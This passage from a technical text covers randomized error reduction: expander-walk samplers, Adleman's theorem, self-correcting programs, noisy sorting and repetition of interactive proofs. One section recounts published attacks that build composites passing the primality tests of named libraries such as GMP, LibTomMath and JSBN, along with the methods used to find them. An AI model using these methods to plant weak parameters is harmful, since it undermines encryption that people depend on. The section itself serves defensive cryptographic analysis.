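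A random walk would be useless on a graph where the strings that give a wrong answer lay close together with few edges leading out, because a walk that started among them would stay there for a long time. Expander graphs have no such clusters. The second largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the matrix of step probabilities, a number λ between 0 and 1, measures how well a graph avoids them. Each step multiplies the unevenness of the walk's distribution over the vertices by at most λ. When λ = 0, the walk is equivalent to independent sampling. In an expander family, the degree d stays fixed and λ stays below some constant less than 1, however large the graph.

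In one of the oldest explicit families, constructed by Grigory Margulis and later analysed by Ofer Gabber and Zvi Galil, the vertices are pairs (x, y) of integers modulo N. The eight neighbours of (x, y) are (x ± 2y, y), (x ± (2y + 1), y), (x, y ± 2x) and (x, y ± (2x + 1)). With N = 2^(m/2), the graph has 2^m vertices, a step uses three random bits, and λ is at most 5√2/8, or about 0.884. A step takes only a few additions, so a walk can be run on a graph with 2^1000 vertices without writing the graph down.

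David Gillman showed in 1993 that the share of wrong runs along such a walk concentrates around its expected value regardless of the size of the graph. Rao and Regev (2017), in *A Sharp Tail Bound for the Expander Random Sampler*, prove a bound that makes the cost easy to calculate. Let S be the number of wrong runs among k. At q = 2/3 the expected value of S is k/3, and their theorem states that for any α between 1 and 1/λ,

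E[α^S] ≤ exp( (α − 1) · (k/3) · (1 − λ)/(1 − αλ) ).

The vote fails when S is at least k/2. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this by α^(−k/2) times the right-hand side. Both factors are exponential in k, and for a suitable α their product shrinks as k grows. On the graph above, 6,655 runs bring the error below one in a million.

Rao and Regev also compare the walk with a simpler process, which reuses the previous string with probability λ and draws a new one otherwise. The left-hand side of the bound is never larger for the walk than for this process. With λ = 0.884, the process reuses its string nearly nine times out of ten, which explains the large number of runs. Running the algorithm only at every fifth vertex replaces λ by λ^5, or 0.54, and reduces the number of runs to 1,364. Each run then uses 15 random bits instead of three, so the total hardly changes.

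The correlation formula shows why the error has no floor here. Two runs w steps apart on the walk have a correlation of at most λ^w, so runs far apart are nearly independent. As the walk gets longer, the average correlation over all pairs falls towards zero, and the effective number of samples grows in proportion to k.

For an algorithm with q = 2/3 that uses 1,000 random bits per run, the three methods compare as follows. The walk uses every fifth vertex, and all the numbers come from the bounds above.

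| Target error | Independent runs | Pairwise independent runs | Expander walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 125 runs, 125,000 bits | 8,000 runs, 2,000 bits | 682 runs, 11,215 bits |
| One in a million | 249 runs, 249,000 bits | 8 million runs, 2,000 bits | 1,364 runs, 21,445 bits |
| One in a trillion | 498 runs, 498,000 bits | 8 trillion runs, 2,000 bits | 2,728 runs, 41,905 bits |

### Samplers that come close to the optimum

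The expander walk is an averaging sampler, a procedure that turns a short random string into many strings whose average result is probably accurate. *Near-Optimal Averaging Samplers and Matrix Samplers* (Xun and Zuckerman, 2025) defines an averaging sampler by requiring that, for any function with values between 0 and 1, the average over the strings lie within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. In a majority vote, ε is the gap g and δ is the target error.

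Any such sampler needs at least log(1/δ)/ε² strings, up to constant factors, which is as many as independent sampling uses. The lower bound on random bits is much smaller, roughly m + log(1/δ). The walk comes close to both lower bounds when the gap ε is large, but it uses about m + log(1/δ)/ε² bits, a number that grows as ε shrinks. At q = 0.51, ε is 0.01 and the factor 1/ε² is 10,000.

The sampler that Xun and Zuckerman construct uses m + O(log(1/δ)) random bits, where O( ) hides a constant factor, so the gap no longer affects the number of random bits. It produces O((log(1/δ)/ε²)^(1+c)) strings, where c is any positive constant chosen in advance. It starts with an earlier sampler by Omer Reingold, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson, which uses few random bits but produces far too many strings, and runs the algorithm on only a small selection of them, picked by their positions in the list. Choosing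 many nearly independent m-bit strings directly would take many random bits, but a position in the list is a much shorter number, so choosing nearly independent positions takes few.

A second version achieves the smallest possible number of strings, up to a constant factor, but uses slightly more random bits. Whether an explicit averaging sampler can reach both limits at once is an open question. Ran Canetti, Guy Even and Oded Goldreich proved that good samplers exist, but their proof doesn't construct one. In the example with 1,000 bits per run and an error of one in a million, about 1,040 random bits would be enough, compared with 21,445 for the walk.

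### Adleman's theorem

If the error is small enough, some single string of coin flips works for all inputs of a given length. Leonard Adleman proved this in 1978 for algorithms with one-sided error, and Charles Bennett and John Gill extended it to two-sided error in 1981.

Suppose an algorithm is right with probability at least 2/3 on each of the 2^n inputs of n bits. By the Chernoff bound, a majority vote over 13n independent runs errs on any given input with probability at most exp(−13n/18), which is less than 2^(−n). The random bits of all 13n runs form one long string R. Consider a table with a row for each input and a column for each possible R, where a cell is marked if that R makes the vote wrong on that input.

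1. In each row, fewer than a 2^(−n) share of the cells have a mark, because the vote errs on each input with probability below 2^(−n).
2. There are 2^n rows. The total number of marks is therefore less than 2^n × 2^(−n) = 1 times the number of columns.
3. With fewer marks than columns, at least one column has no mark. The R of that column gives the right answer on every input of length n.

Step 2 is a union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent, so the bound holds even though every input uses the same R.

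In the Miller-Rabin test, for example, a composite passes 32 rounds with probability at most 4^(−32) = 2^(−64), and there are fewer than 2^64 composites below 2^64. Some string of coin flips therefore makes 32 rounds give the right answer for every number in this range. In fact, twelve bases, the primes from 2 to 37, are enough to expose every odd composite below 2^64, and the smallest composite that passes all twelve has 24 digits.

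That list works because mathematicians have searched the whole range. Such a search is infeasible for numbers of 1,024 bits, and the proof doesn't show how else to find the right R. The proof also needs far more rounds than programs normally run, since reducing 4^(−k) to 2^(−1024) takes 512 rounds. With fewer rounds, the union bound no longer rules out composites that pass, and anyone who knows the bases can look for one.

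As with Freivalds' check, the error bound doesn't cover an input chosen by someone who already knows the coins. Drawing R once and publishing it would be safe if the error on each n-bit input were below 2^(−2n), since a random R would then fail on some input with probability below 2^(−n). Reaching that error level for 1,024-bit numbers takes more than 1,024 rounds of the Miller-Rabin test, while widely used software has relied on 15 or fewer.

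### Attacks on primality tests with fixed or predictable bases

The number 8,911 = 7 × 19 × 67 is composite, and the test detects this with a random base in four cases out of five. A program that always uses base 3 reports it as prime every time, because 3 is not a square modulo any of the three factors. For a prime p, raising a non-square to the power (p − 1)/2 leaves remainder −1 modulo p, and so does raising it to any odd multiple of that power. The first number in the test's sequence is 3^4455, and 4,455 is an odd multiple of (p − 1)/2 for each factor (3, 9 and 33). So 3^4455 leaves remainder −1 modulo 7, 19 and 67, and therefore modulo 8,911, which is a result the test accepts as consistent with a prime.

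Longer lists of bases fail in the same way. Release 1 of the computer algebra system Axiom used the ten primes from 3 to 31, and the 29-digit composite mentioned earlier, which Gerhard Jaeschke found, passes all ten. Davenport also reports a 46-digit composite by François Arnault that passes the first ten primes. It has the form (K + 1)(2K + 1) with both factors prime. For each base, about a quarter of the possible values of K produce a number that passes, so a random search would need about 4^10, or a million, suitable candidates. Each fixed base therefore makes the attacker's search about four times longer, but the composite it finds will pass on every copy of the program. Random bases would reduce the maximum chance that a chosen composite passes by a factor of four per round.

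Arnault then found a way to avoid most of that search. His doctoral thesis, *Sur quelques tests probabilistes de primalité* (1993), gives two methods for building composites that the tests in Axiom and Maple, another computer algebra system, declare prime. One generalizes the example of 8,911. Whether a base a is a square modulo a prime p depends only on the remainder of p when divided by 4a. Fooling a list of bases therefore requires primes that meet a list of conditions on their remainders, which the Chinese remainder theorem combines into one. The remaining search is for primes that satisfy this combined condition. An extra base adds a condition and makes the composite longer, but it doesn't multiply the search by four.

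Arnault did not regard this as a practical danger. He thought it reasonable to assume that no such error had ever happened in these systems except when someone set out to cause it, and he considered the tests safe enough for commercial uses such as selling cryptographic keys. That is plausible when a program tests random numbers it generated itself, but some programs test numbers that another party has sent them.

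In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) examined this situation in widely used cryptographic and arithmetic libraries. For several of them, they constructed composites that pass the library's primality test every time.

| Library | Source of the bases | Composite that always passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptlib | The first primes, at most 100 of them | 2,329 bits, any permitted number of rounds |
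| LibTomMath | The first primes, at most 256 of them | 7,023 bits, any permitted number of rounds |
| JSBN | Random choice among the primes below 1,000 | 4,279 bits, any number of rounds |
| Mini-GMP | Values of x² + x + 41 for x = 0, 1, 2, ... | 2,960 bits, up to 101 rounds |
| GNU GMP | Random number generator with a constant starting state | 1,024 bits, up to 15 rounds |

JSBN, a JavaScript library, chooses a new random base in each round, but it chooses from only 168 primes, and the composite passes with every one of them. So q(x) is zero on this input, however many times JSBN draws from those primes. LibTomMath's documentation gives an error of at most 4^(−t) for t rounds, but that bound holds only for random bases.

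GNU GMP draws its bases from the full range, so a composite built to pass for a fixed list of small prime bases can still fail its test. But its generator starts in the same state at every call, so the bases depend only on the number being tested. Albrecht and colleagues searched among products (2x + 1)(4x + 1) of two primes, which pass for a random base with probability close to 1/4. About one such product in a billion passes 15 rounds, the minimum that GMP's documentation recommended. They chose x so that both factors were more likely to be prime and the product would also pass GMP's preliminary test. The search took 33,885 core-hours and found a composite that passes 15 rounds every time.

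OpenSSL, the most widely used library of the group, had a different problem. It drew fresh bases from a secure generator, but it ran only two rounds for numbers of 1,300 bits or more. Its documentation gave an error below 2^(−80). That figure is an average over random numbers, and it is correct for them because most large composites fail almost every base. But an attacker can choose the number being tested, and for the worst composites two rounds give an error of 1/16. Reaching 2^(−80) for those composites takes 40 rounds.

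These failures can compromise encryption. In the Diffie-Hellman method, two parties agree on a secret key over an open line, and the key's security depends on a large prime q. Albrecht and colleagues give a 256-bit composite q that GMP accepts as prime after 15 rounds. An attacker can work with its two factors separately and recover the secret in about 2^64 steps, instead of the roughly 2^128 needed when q is prime. OpenSSL was not vulnerable to this attack because it also required 2q + 1 to be prime, and Albrecht and colleagues' method produces no useful composites that satisfy both conditions.

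Other primality tests have the same weakness. In *Ours goes to 211*, Alcantarilla Sánchez, Cottaar and colleagues (2026) constructed a composite that passes the Solovay-Strassen test with each of the first 47 primes as its base. A composite passes this test with a random base with probability at most 1/2, so it would pass with all of 47 independently chosen random bases with probability at most 2^(−47).

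Albrecht and colleagues first recommend the Baillie-PSW test, which needs no randomness. It combines one Miller-Rabin round in base 2 with a different kind of test, the Lucas test. Nobody has found a composite that passes both, and a search has ruled out any below 2^64. No theorem rules out larger ones, and Carl Pomerance has given a heuristic argument that infinitely many exist. Albrecht and colleagues advise libraries that keep the Miller-Rabin test to use bases that do not depend only on the number under test, and to run enough rounds for the worst case.

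## Errors that return with the question, and asking related questions instead

Suppose a deterministic program is wrong on a fraction of all inputs. It repeats its errors every time it runs on the same input, so a majority vote over those runs can't remove them. For some functions, the value at one input can be computed from the values at a few others, and the program may be right about those. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, used this fact to turn a program that is right on most inputs into a randomized algorithm that is probably right on every input.

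### Correcting a linear function

A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. One example is multiplication by a fixed number modulo a prime. To find f(x) with a faulty program P, the self-corrector draws r uniformly at random from all possible inputs and computes

P(x + r) − P(r).

If P is right at both points, the result is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Since r is uniformly random, P is wrong at r with probability e. The input x + r is also uniformly random, because each input z equals x + r for exactly one r, namely z − x. So P is wrong at x + r with probability e too. By the union bound, the probability that at least one answer is wrong is at most 2e, even though the two inputs depend on each other.

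For example, let f(x) = 3x modulo 7, and let P be right everywhere except at x = 5, where it always returns 2 instead of 1. The self-corrector gives the following results.

| r | 5 + r (mod 7) | P(5 + r) | P(r) | Difference (mod 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 (wrong) |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 (right) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 (right) |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 (right) |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 (right) |
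| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 (wrong) |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 (right) |

One trial is right with probability 5/7, so its error is 2/7, exactly 2e. A trial is less reliable than P on the inputs that P gets right. For example, P(3) = 2 is correct, but P(3 + r) − P(r) is wrong for r = 2 and r = 5. The self-corrector spreads the single error evenly over the nonzero inputs, so q(x) is 5/7 on each of them instead of 1 on five and 0 on the sixth.

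Each new trial draws a new r, so the trials are independent and the Chernoff bound applies. With e = 0.1, a trial is right with probability at least 0.8 on every input, and the gap g is at least 0.3. The formula for the number of runs gives ln(1,000,000)/(2 × 0.09) = 76.8, so a majority vote over 77 trials, or 154 calls to P, is wrong with probability less than one in a million. With e = 0.2, the guaranteed gap falls to 0.1 and the same error bound takes 691 trials, and at e = 1/4 the guaranteed gap is zero.

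For some linear functions, no method can correct a program that is wrong on a quarter of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits and f adds up a fixed selection of the bits modulo 2. Any two different functions of this kind disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A program could match both functions where they agree, match one on half of the remaining inputs, and match the other on the rest. It would then be wrong on a quarter of all inputs whichever function it was meant to compute, and no method could tell from its answers alone which one that was. In *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube*, Amireddy, Behera and colleagues correct errors on up to nearly a quarter of the inputs in a more general setting, where the inputs are still strings of bits but the values can come from any field.

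### What makes the correction valid

The argument works only if x + r is uniformly random for every x. Suppose P is wrong on one unbroken block containing a tenth of the inputs, and x lies in the middle of it. If r came from a small range, say 1 to 100, x + r would nearly always fall in the same block and the trials would keep failing. Drawing r from the whole range reduces each trial's probability of error to at most 0.2.

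The fraction e must also be measured over uniformly random inputs. A program may be right on 99 per cent of the inputs its users supply because most of them are small numbers. If it fails on most large numbers, the self-corrector will make its answers to those users worse, because x + r and r are usually large.

Finally, the method depends on knowing that f is linear, which also lets us test P without a list of right answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a tester that draws two random inputs a and b and checks whether P(a + b) = P(a) + P(b). A program that computes 2x instead of 3x would pass this check every time, so the tester also checks a relation between neighbouring inputs, which for f(x) = 3x is P(z + 1) = P(z) + 3.

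For multiplication modulo a number R, the tester rejects the program if more than 1/144 of the sum checks fail. Each check calls the program at three uniformly random points, so a program that is wrong on a fraction e = 1/864 of inputs fails at most 3/864 = 1/288 of the checks on average, which is half the threshold. The tester almost certainly rejects any program with e of 1/16 or more. To keep the tester's error probability at one in a million, it makes about 17,500 sum checks and 490 neighbour checks. Programs with e between 1/864 and 1/16 may pass or fail, but the self-corrector works for all of them. It splits each factor into two random parts, x = a + b and y = c + d, and adds the four products ac, ad, bc and bd. With e at most 1/16, all four are right with probability at least 3/4, and 111 trials bring the error probability below one in a million.

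### Other functions with a random self-reduction

Linearity is one source of a random self-reduction, which computes a function at any input from its values at inputs that are each uniformly random. If a program gives wrong answers on a fraction e of inputs and the reduction uses c random inputs, each trial errs with probability at most ce, so a majority vote over independent trials works when e is below 1/(2c).

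Richard Lipton found a reduction for polynomials over a finite field. It computes a polynomial f of degree d at a point x from values of f along a random line through x. The line consists of the points x + tr, where r is a random point, and each point with t ≠ 0 is uniformly random. The function h(t) = f(x + tr) is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so the d + 1 values h(1), ..., h(d + 1) determine it, including h(0) = f(x). The method therefore needs d + 1 calls per trial and a field with more than d + 1 elements.

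Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, points out that this applies to the permanent, which has the same terms as the determinant but no minus signs. No efficient algorithm for it is known. The permanent of an n by n matrix is a polynomial of degree n, so an efficient program that computed it on all but a fraction below 1/(2n + 2) of matrices would yield an efficient randomized algorithm for every matrix. Therefore, if the permanent is infeasible to compute on some matrices, no efficient program can be right on nearly all matrices. The same reasoning applies to any function with an efficient random self-reduction.

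Self-correction also protects cryptographic hardware. An attacker who disturbs a chip's supply voltage can make it compute a wrong RSA signature, and in a common implementation one wrong signature is enough to reveal the secret key. In *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*, Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024) replace operations such as modular multiplication with randomized versions and take a majority vote over several trials. The chip then works on random numbers instead of the secret ones, so its power consumption also reveals less about the key. In their measurements, this leakage fell by two orders of magnitude.

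### Finding reductions automatically

For forty years, researchers had to derive each random self-reduction by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) presents Bitween, a program that looks for them in data. Bitween starts with a program for a function f and five expressions for its input: x + r, x − r, x·r, x and r. It runs the program on these inputs for many random x and r, and multiplies the outputs together in every combination up to a chosen degree. It then uses linear regression to look for an equation relating these products. After each fit, it discards the terms with small coefficients and refits the rest. When no more terms drop out, it rounds the remaining coefficients to simple fractions and tries to verify the equation formally.

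From 15 random samples, Bitween found what Erata and colleagues believe is the first known reduction for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is common in neural networks:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

The formula follows from the rule e^(x+r) = e^x · e^r. The ratio σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals e^x, so dividing its value at x + r by its value at r gives its value at x. Solving for σ(x) gives the equation above.

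The benchmark contains 80 functions from science and machine learning, including logarithms, trigonometric functions and neural network activation functions. Bitween found reductions for 43 of them (54 per cent) with linear regression, which did better than genetic programming and the other search methods that Erata and colleagues tried. In a second version, a language model proposes new ways of choosing the inputs and uses Bitween's tools to test them. That version found reductions for 64 functions (80 per cent).

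These rates count the equations found, but an equation is not always enough to correct a faulty program. There is no uniform distribution over all real numbers, so x + r cannot be exactly uniform over them. Drawing r from a very wide range would make x + r nearly uniform, but it would also send many of the calls to large inputs, where the sigmoid program in the example fails. That program approximates e^(−x) by the first 30 terms of a power series, which works for small x, but at x = 20 the program returns a number close to 0 when the right answer is close to 1.

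### A limit for NP problems

A random self-reduction for satisfiability, the question of whether a logical formula has a solution, would be very useful in practice, because programs that solve most formulas could then solve all of them. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 that neither satisfiability nor any other NP-complete problem (one to which every problem in NP reduces) is likely to have a non-adaptive random self-reduction. A non-adaptive reduction chooses all its queries before seeing any answer, as P(x + r) − P(r) does. If an NP-complete problem had one, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. This hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes of problems that begins with P and NP, and most complexity theorists believe that it never stops growing.

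In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) describe their extension of this result to non-adaptive reductions whose queries can have any distribution. The extension does not rule out reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers, or reductions that examine the program's code instead of only calling it. Harder problems can still have self-correctors. Feigenbaum and Fortnow also found them for some problems that are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains all of NP.

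Wrong answers about satisfiability do become correctable if they fall at random places. Nareddy and Mishra (2025), in *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory*, consider a table of answers for every formula of a given size, in which just under half of the answers, chosen at random, are wrong. Renaming a formula's variables doesn't change whether it has a solution, but it usually leads to a different entry in the table. Because the errors are random, most of the entries for the renamed versions are probably right, and a majority vote recovers the answer. A formula with too few distinct versions for a vote has so much symmetry that a direct method solves it quickly. For nearly all placements of the errors, this works for every formula in the table.

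The assumption about random places is essential, because renaming a formula doesn't produce a uniformly random one. The renamed versions have the same structure as the original, so a real program that fails on the original because of its structure will probably fail on them as well.

### Sorting when repeated comparisons err independently

Sorting uses related questions differently. A sorting algorithm compares items two at a time, and because order is transitive, comparing items a and b with other items can also help determine how a and b compare. Suppose each comparison is wrong with probability p < 1/2.

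Majority voting makes sorting with unreliable comparisons work if each repeated comparison errs independently of the earlier ones. Sorting n items takes about n log₂ n comparisons when none can be wrong. Replacing each comparison with a majority vote over O(log n) repetitions brings its error probability below 1/n², so by a union bound all the votes are correct with high probability. The total is O(n log² n) comparisons.

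Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal reduced the number of comparisons to O(n log n) in 1994. Their algorithm inserts the items one at a time by binary search, and the search can step back when later comparisons contradict an earlier one. Because the search can undo a mistake, most comparisons don't need many repetitions.

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact cost for large n, which is n log₂ n times

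1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)).

Here I(p) is the information in bits that one comparison provides. At p = 0.1 it is 0.53, so collecting enough information to identify the order takes 1/0.53, or 1.88, times as many comparisons as error-free sorting. The second term, 0.39 at p = 0.1, accounts for the comparisons needed to confirm each pair of neighbours with an error below 1/n, using the sequential rule of repeating a comparison until one answer has a large enough lead. In total, noisy sorting takes about 2.28 times as many comparisons as error-free sorting.

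### Sorting when the errors persist

Many applications allow only one comparison of each pair. Two football teams may play each other only once in a season, or a single expert may judge each pair of items. Braverman and Mossel study this case in *Noisy sorting without resampling* (2007). In their model, each pair has one fixed result, which is correct with probability at least 1/2 + g, and errors on different pairs are independent.

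No algorithm can then reliably recover the exact order. If a and b are neighbours in the true order, every other item is either above both of them or below both, so comparisons with other items don't help determine which of the two is larger. The only evidence is one comparison between a and b, which may be wrong. With p = 0.1, even an algorithm that was given the true order of 1,000 items except for the order within each of 500 neighbouring pairs would get about 50 of those pairs the wrong way round.

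When two items are further apart, comparisons with the items between them provide evidence that repeating a comparison can't. Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Suppose for simplicity that all items but one are in their true places. Placing the last one m places away from its true place reverses its order with m other items. The wrong place can contradict as few comparisons as the true one only if at least half of the item's comparisons with those m items are wrong. By the Chernoff bound, this has probability at most exp(−2mg²).

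For p = 0.1, the gap is 0.4 and the bound is exp(−0.32m). With 1,000 items, a union bound over all items and distances shows that, with probability above 99 per cent, no item would end up 43 or more places from its true position. For a million items, the distance is 64. The distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of items because the error probability falls exponentially with m.

In reality, the other items may be out of place too. Braverman and Mossel first bound the total displacement, the sum of all the items' distances from their true positions. An order with total displacement D differs from the true order on at least D/2 pairs, so it does at least as well as the true order with probability at most exp(−Dg²). The number of orders with total displacement at most cn grows only exponentially in n, so for a large enough constant c, the union bound shows that the total displacement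 is at most cn with high probability. They then show that an item can be far out of place only if many items near it are too, which would make the total displacement too large. So every item is within O(log n) of its true position.

Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, report that no algorithm can improve on either result by more than a constant factor. Among n items, some will by chance be compared wrongly with about log n of their nearest neighbours, and no other comparisons can fully make up for these errors.

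Braverman and Mossel's algorithm needs only O(n log n) comparisons, but processing them takes impractically long. According to Geissmann and colleagues, the analysis gives a running time of n^(3 + c), where c = 110,525/(1/2 − p)⁴ for a failure probability of 1/n. At p = 0.1, c is more than four million. Geissmann and colleagues' own algorithm takes O(n log n) time and achieves the same accuracy up to constant factors, provided that p is below 1/16. Persistent errors therefore limit the accuracy of sorting but do not have to make it slower.

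### When related questions can replace fresh coins

The self-corrector and the sorting algorithm get their randomness from different sources. The self-corrector draws r itself, so an adversary may choose which inputs P gets wrong, as long as there are few enough of them and the choice doesn't depend on r. The sorting algorithm can't randomize an item's comparisons this way, so it relies on the errors being random and independent across pairs. Braverman and Mossel note that their proofs also extend to dependent errors if each comparison is right with probability at least 1/2 + g, whatever the results of the others.

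Human judgments may not meet even this weaker condition. A judge who consistently underrates one item will tend to rank it too low in every comparison. The comparisons then agree with one another, but the item can still end up any distance from its true position. Asking the judge about more pairs only adds answers with the same bias.

Changing a question slightly carries a similar risk. A paraphrased prompt to an AI model keeps the meaning of the original, so the model may fail again for the same reason. The self-corrector avoids this because x + r has the same distribution for every x. Each query on its own therefore reveals nothing about x, and x cannot make errors recur from one trial to the next. A paraphrase or a formula with renamed variables still reveals most of the original question, so a vote over such variants can be trusted only with separate evidence that their errors are nearly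 independent and that most of the answers are right.

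## Repeating an interactive proof with a single prover

In an interactive proof, the errors come from a cheating prover that tries to make the verifier accept a false claim. The prover remembers every earlier copy of the protocol and can choose each answer based on all the others. We therefore can't safely assume that these errors occur at random, as we do for wrong comparisons in the sorting algorithm. The verifier controls only its own coin flips, so all the independence needed for error reduction has to come from them.

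### A proof that two graphs are not isomorphic

A graph is a set of numbered vertices with edges joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one turns it into the other. To show that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can send the renumbering, which is easy to check. Nobody knows a comparably short written proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, but there is a short interactive one. The interactive proof for graphs G₀ and G₁ runs as follows.

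1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose i = 0 or i = 1.
2. The verifier renumbers the vertices of G_i at random and sends the resulting graph H.
3. The prover replies with a guess at i.
4. The verifier accepts if the guess is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H is a renumbering of only one of them. A prover with unlimited computing power can find out which by trying every renumbering, so completeness is 1.

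If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can't learn anything about i from H. For example, let G₀ be the path 1–2–3–4 and G₁ the path 2–3–1–4. Four vertices can be renumbered in 24 ways, but this gives only 12 different paths because reversing a path doesn't change it. Each of the 12 comes from exactly two renumberings of G₀ and exactly two of G₁, so i = 0 and i = 1 are equally likely whichever H the prover sees. The same holds for any isomorphic pair. If σ turns G₀ into G₁, each renumbering that turns G₁ into H can be paired with one that turns G₀ into H, namely σ followed by that renumbering. The prover therefore guesses i correctly with probability exactly 1/2, which is the soundness error.

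### Sequential repetition

The outcomes of repeated runs of Freivalds' check are independent because the wrong product is fixed before the runs start, but the outcomes of repeated copies of an interactive proof aren't always independent. For example, in some protocols a prover could do its best in the second copy if it succeeded in the first, and otherwise fail the second on purpose. A proof that repetition works therefore has to bound the prover's chance of succeeding in each copy given everything that happened before, rather than just multiply the separate probabilities.

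Suppose the claim is false, the soundness error is s, and the verifier accepts at the end only if it accepts in all k copies.

1. Fix everything that has happened in the first j − 1 copies, including all the messages, the verifier's coins and the contents of the prover's memory.
2. The verifier now draws new coins for copy j. Their distribution is the same as if copy j were the only one.
3. With its memory fixed, the prover follows some particular strategy in copy j. The soundness error bounds every strategy for a single copy, including those that start with a memory full of old conversations. The verifier therefore accepts copy j with probability at most s.
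4. This is true of every possible history, so it is also true on average over the histories in which the verifier accepted the first j − 1 copies. Each further copy multiplies the probability that all copies so far have succeeded by at most s.

After k copies the probability is at most s^k. For the graph protocol, 20 copies bring it below one in a million.

The proof assumes nothing about the prover's behavior, and only step 2 requires the verifier's coins to be fresh. The practical drawback of sequential repetition is that k copies take k times as many rounds of messages. *Parallel repetition* avoids this by running all the copies at once. According to *Computational Complexity*, lecture notes from EPFL, it also reduces the error, but the proof is more complicated.

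### Answering after seeing every question

In the parallel version of the graph protocol, the verifier sends k renumbered graphs at once, and the prover replies with k guesses. Suppose again that G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic. Each graph then gives the prover no information about its own secret bit, and the other graphs add none because the verifier made each one with separate coins. All 2^k strings of secret bits are therefore equally likely given what the prover has seen, so whichever string it sends is correct with probability exactly 2^(−k).

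This argument requires questions that reveal nothing about the right answers. In most protocols they reveal something, and the step-by-step proof for sequential repetition fails because the prover's reply in copy 1 may depend on the question in copy 2. Copy 1 is therefore never over while the coins of copy 2 are still unknown. The prover might make its successes in the two copies coincide, as they would in two runs that share their coins.

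A single prover can't do this in any protocol. *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems* (Goldreich, 2025) proves it by describing the conversation as a game tree. Each node is a possible history of messages, and its value is the prover's best chance of convincing the verifier from that point.

- At the end of the conversation, once the verifier's coins are known, the value is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if not.
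- Where the verifier moves next, the value is the average of the values of the possible next nodes, weighted by their probabilities.
- Where the prover moves next, the value is the maximum of the values of the possible next nodes.

The value at the root is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept.

For example, suppose a verifier asks question a or question b with equal probability, and the prover has two possible replies to each. The replies to question a lead to acceptance with probability 0.5 and 0.3, and the replies to question b with probability 0.7 and 0.2. The prover chooses the better reply to each question, so the value of the tree is the average of 0.5 and 0.7, which is 0.6. In two parallel copies, the prover sees one of four equally likely pairs of questions. Its best chance of succeeding in both copies is 0.25 for (a, a), 0.35 for each of (a,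 b) and (b, a), and 0.49 for (b, b). The average is 0.36, which is 0.6².

For k copies of any protocol, each node of the combined tree consists of k nodes of the single tree, one for each copy. Goldreich works backwards from the end of the conversation to show that the combined node's value is the product of the values of those k nodes.

1. At the end, the verifier accepts only if all k copies accept, so the value is 1 if all k separate values are 1, and otherwise 0. In both cases it is their product.
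2. Where the prover moves, it may choose any combination of k replies. The values are never negative, so the largest product comes from taking the largest value in each copy. The maximum of the products is the product of the maxima.
3. Where the verifier moves, its messages in different copies are independent. A copy's history rules out some of that copy's possible coins but gives no information about the coins of any other copy. The average of the products is therefore the product of the averages.

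The prover's best chance of succeeding in all k copies is exactly the k-th power of its best chance in one, so the soundness error is at most s^k. The prover gains nothing from seeing the questions from all the copies before answering. Goldreich's proof also covers k different claims, where the best chance of succeeding in all of them is the product of the separate best chances.

The tree assumes one prover who sees the whole history and can find the best reply. Two provers who each see only their own questions cannot choose replies this way, and *Quantum Proofs* (2016), a survey by Thomas Vidick and John Watrous, gives an example in which parallel repetition does not reduce the error to s^k. In an interactive argument, s bounds the success probability only of cheating provers with limited computing power, so it may be far below the value of the tree.

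### What happens if the verifier reuses coins

Step 3 fails if the verifier reuses coin tosses across copies. In the graph protocol, each copy uses one toss to choose the secret bit i and further tosses to choose the renumbering. For the two isomorphic paths above, the prover's best chance of succeeding in all k parallel copies depends on which of these tosses the verifier reuses.

| Coins shared by all k copies | Best chance of a cheating prover |
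|---|---|
| None | 2^(−k) |
| The secret bit and the renumbering | 1/2 |
| The secret bit only | 1/2 |
| The renumbering only | 1 − 2^(−k) |

If the verifier reuses the secret bit, one guess is right in every copy or wrong in every copy, so repetition has no effect.

Reusing only the renumbering, with a new coin toss for every secret bit, is worse than not repeating the protocol at all. Every graph the verifier sends is then either the renumbered G₀ or the renumbered G₁. The original paths 1–2–3–4 and 2–3–1–4 share only the edge between vertices 2 and 3. It is the middle edge of G₀ but an end edge of G₁, and renumbering both paths in the same way doesn't change this. If the prover sees two different graphs, it can use the shared edge to tell which is which and so learn every secret bit. It has to guess only if all k bits are equal, which has probability 2^(−(k−1)), and even then it is right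 half the time. With 20 copies, the verifier accepts the false claim more than 99.9999 per cent of the time.

### Protocols in which an honest prover can fail

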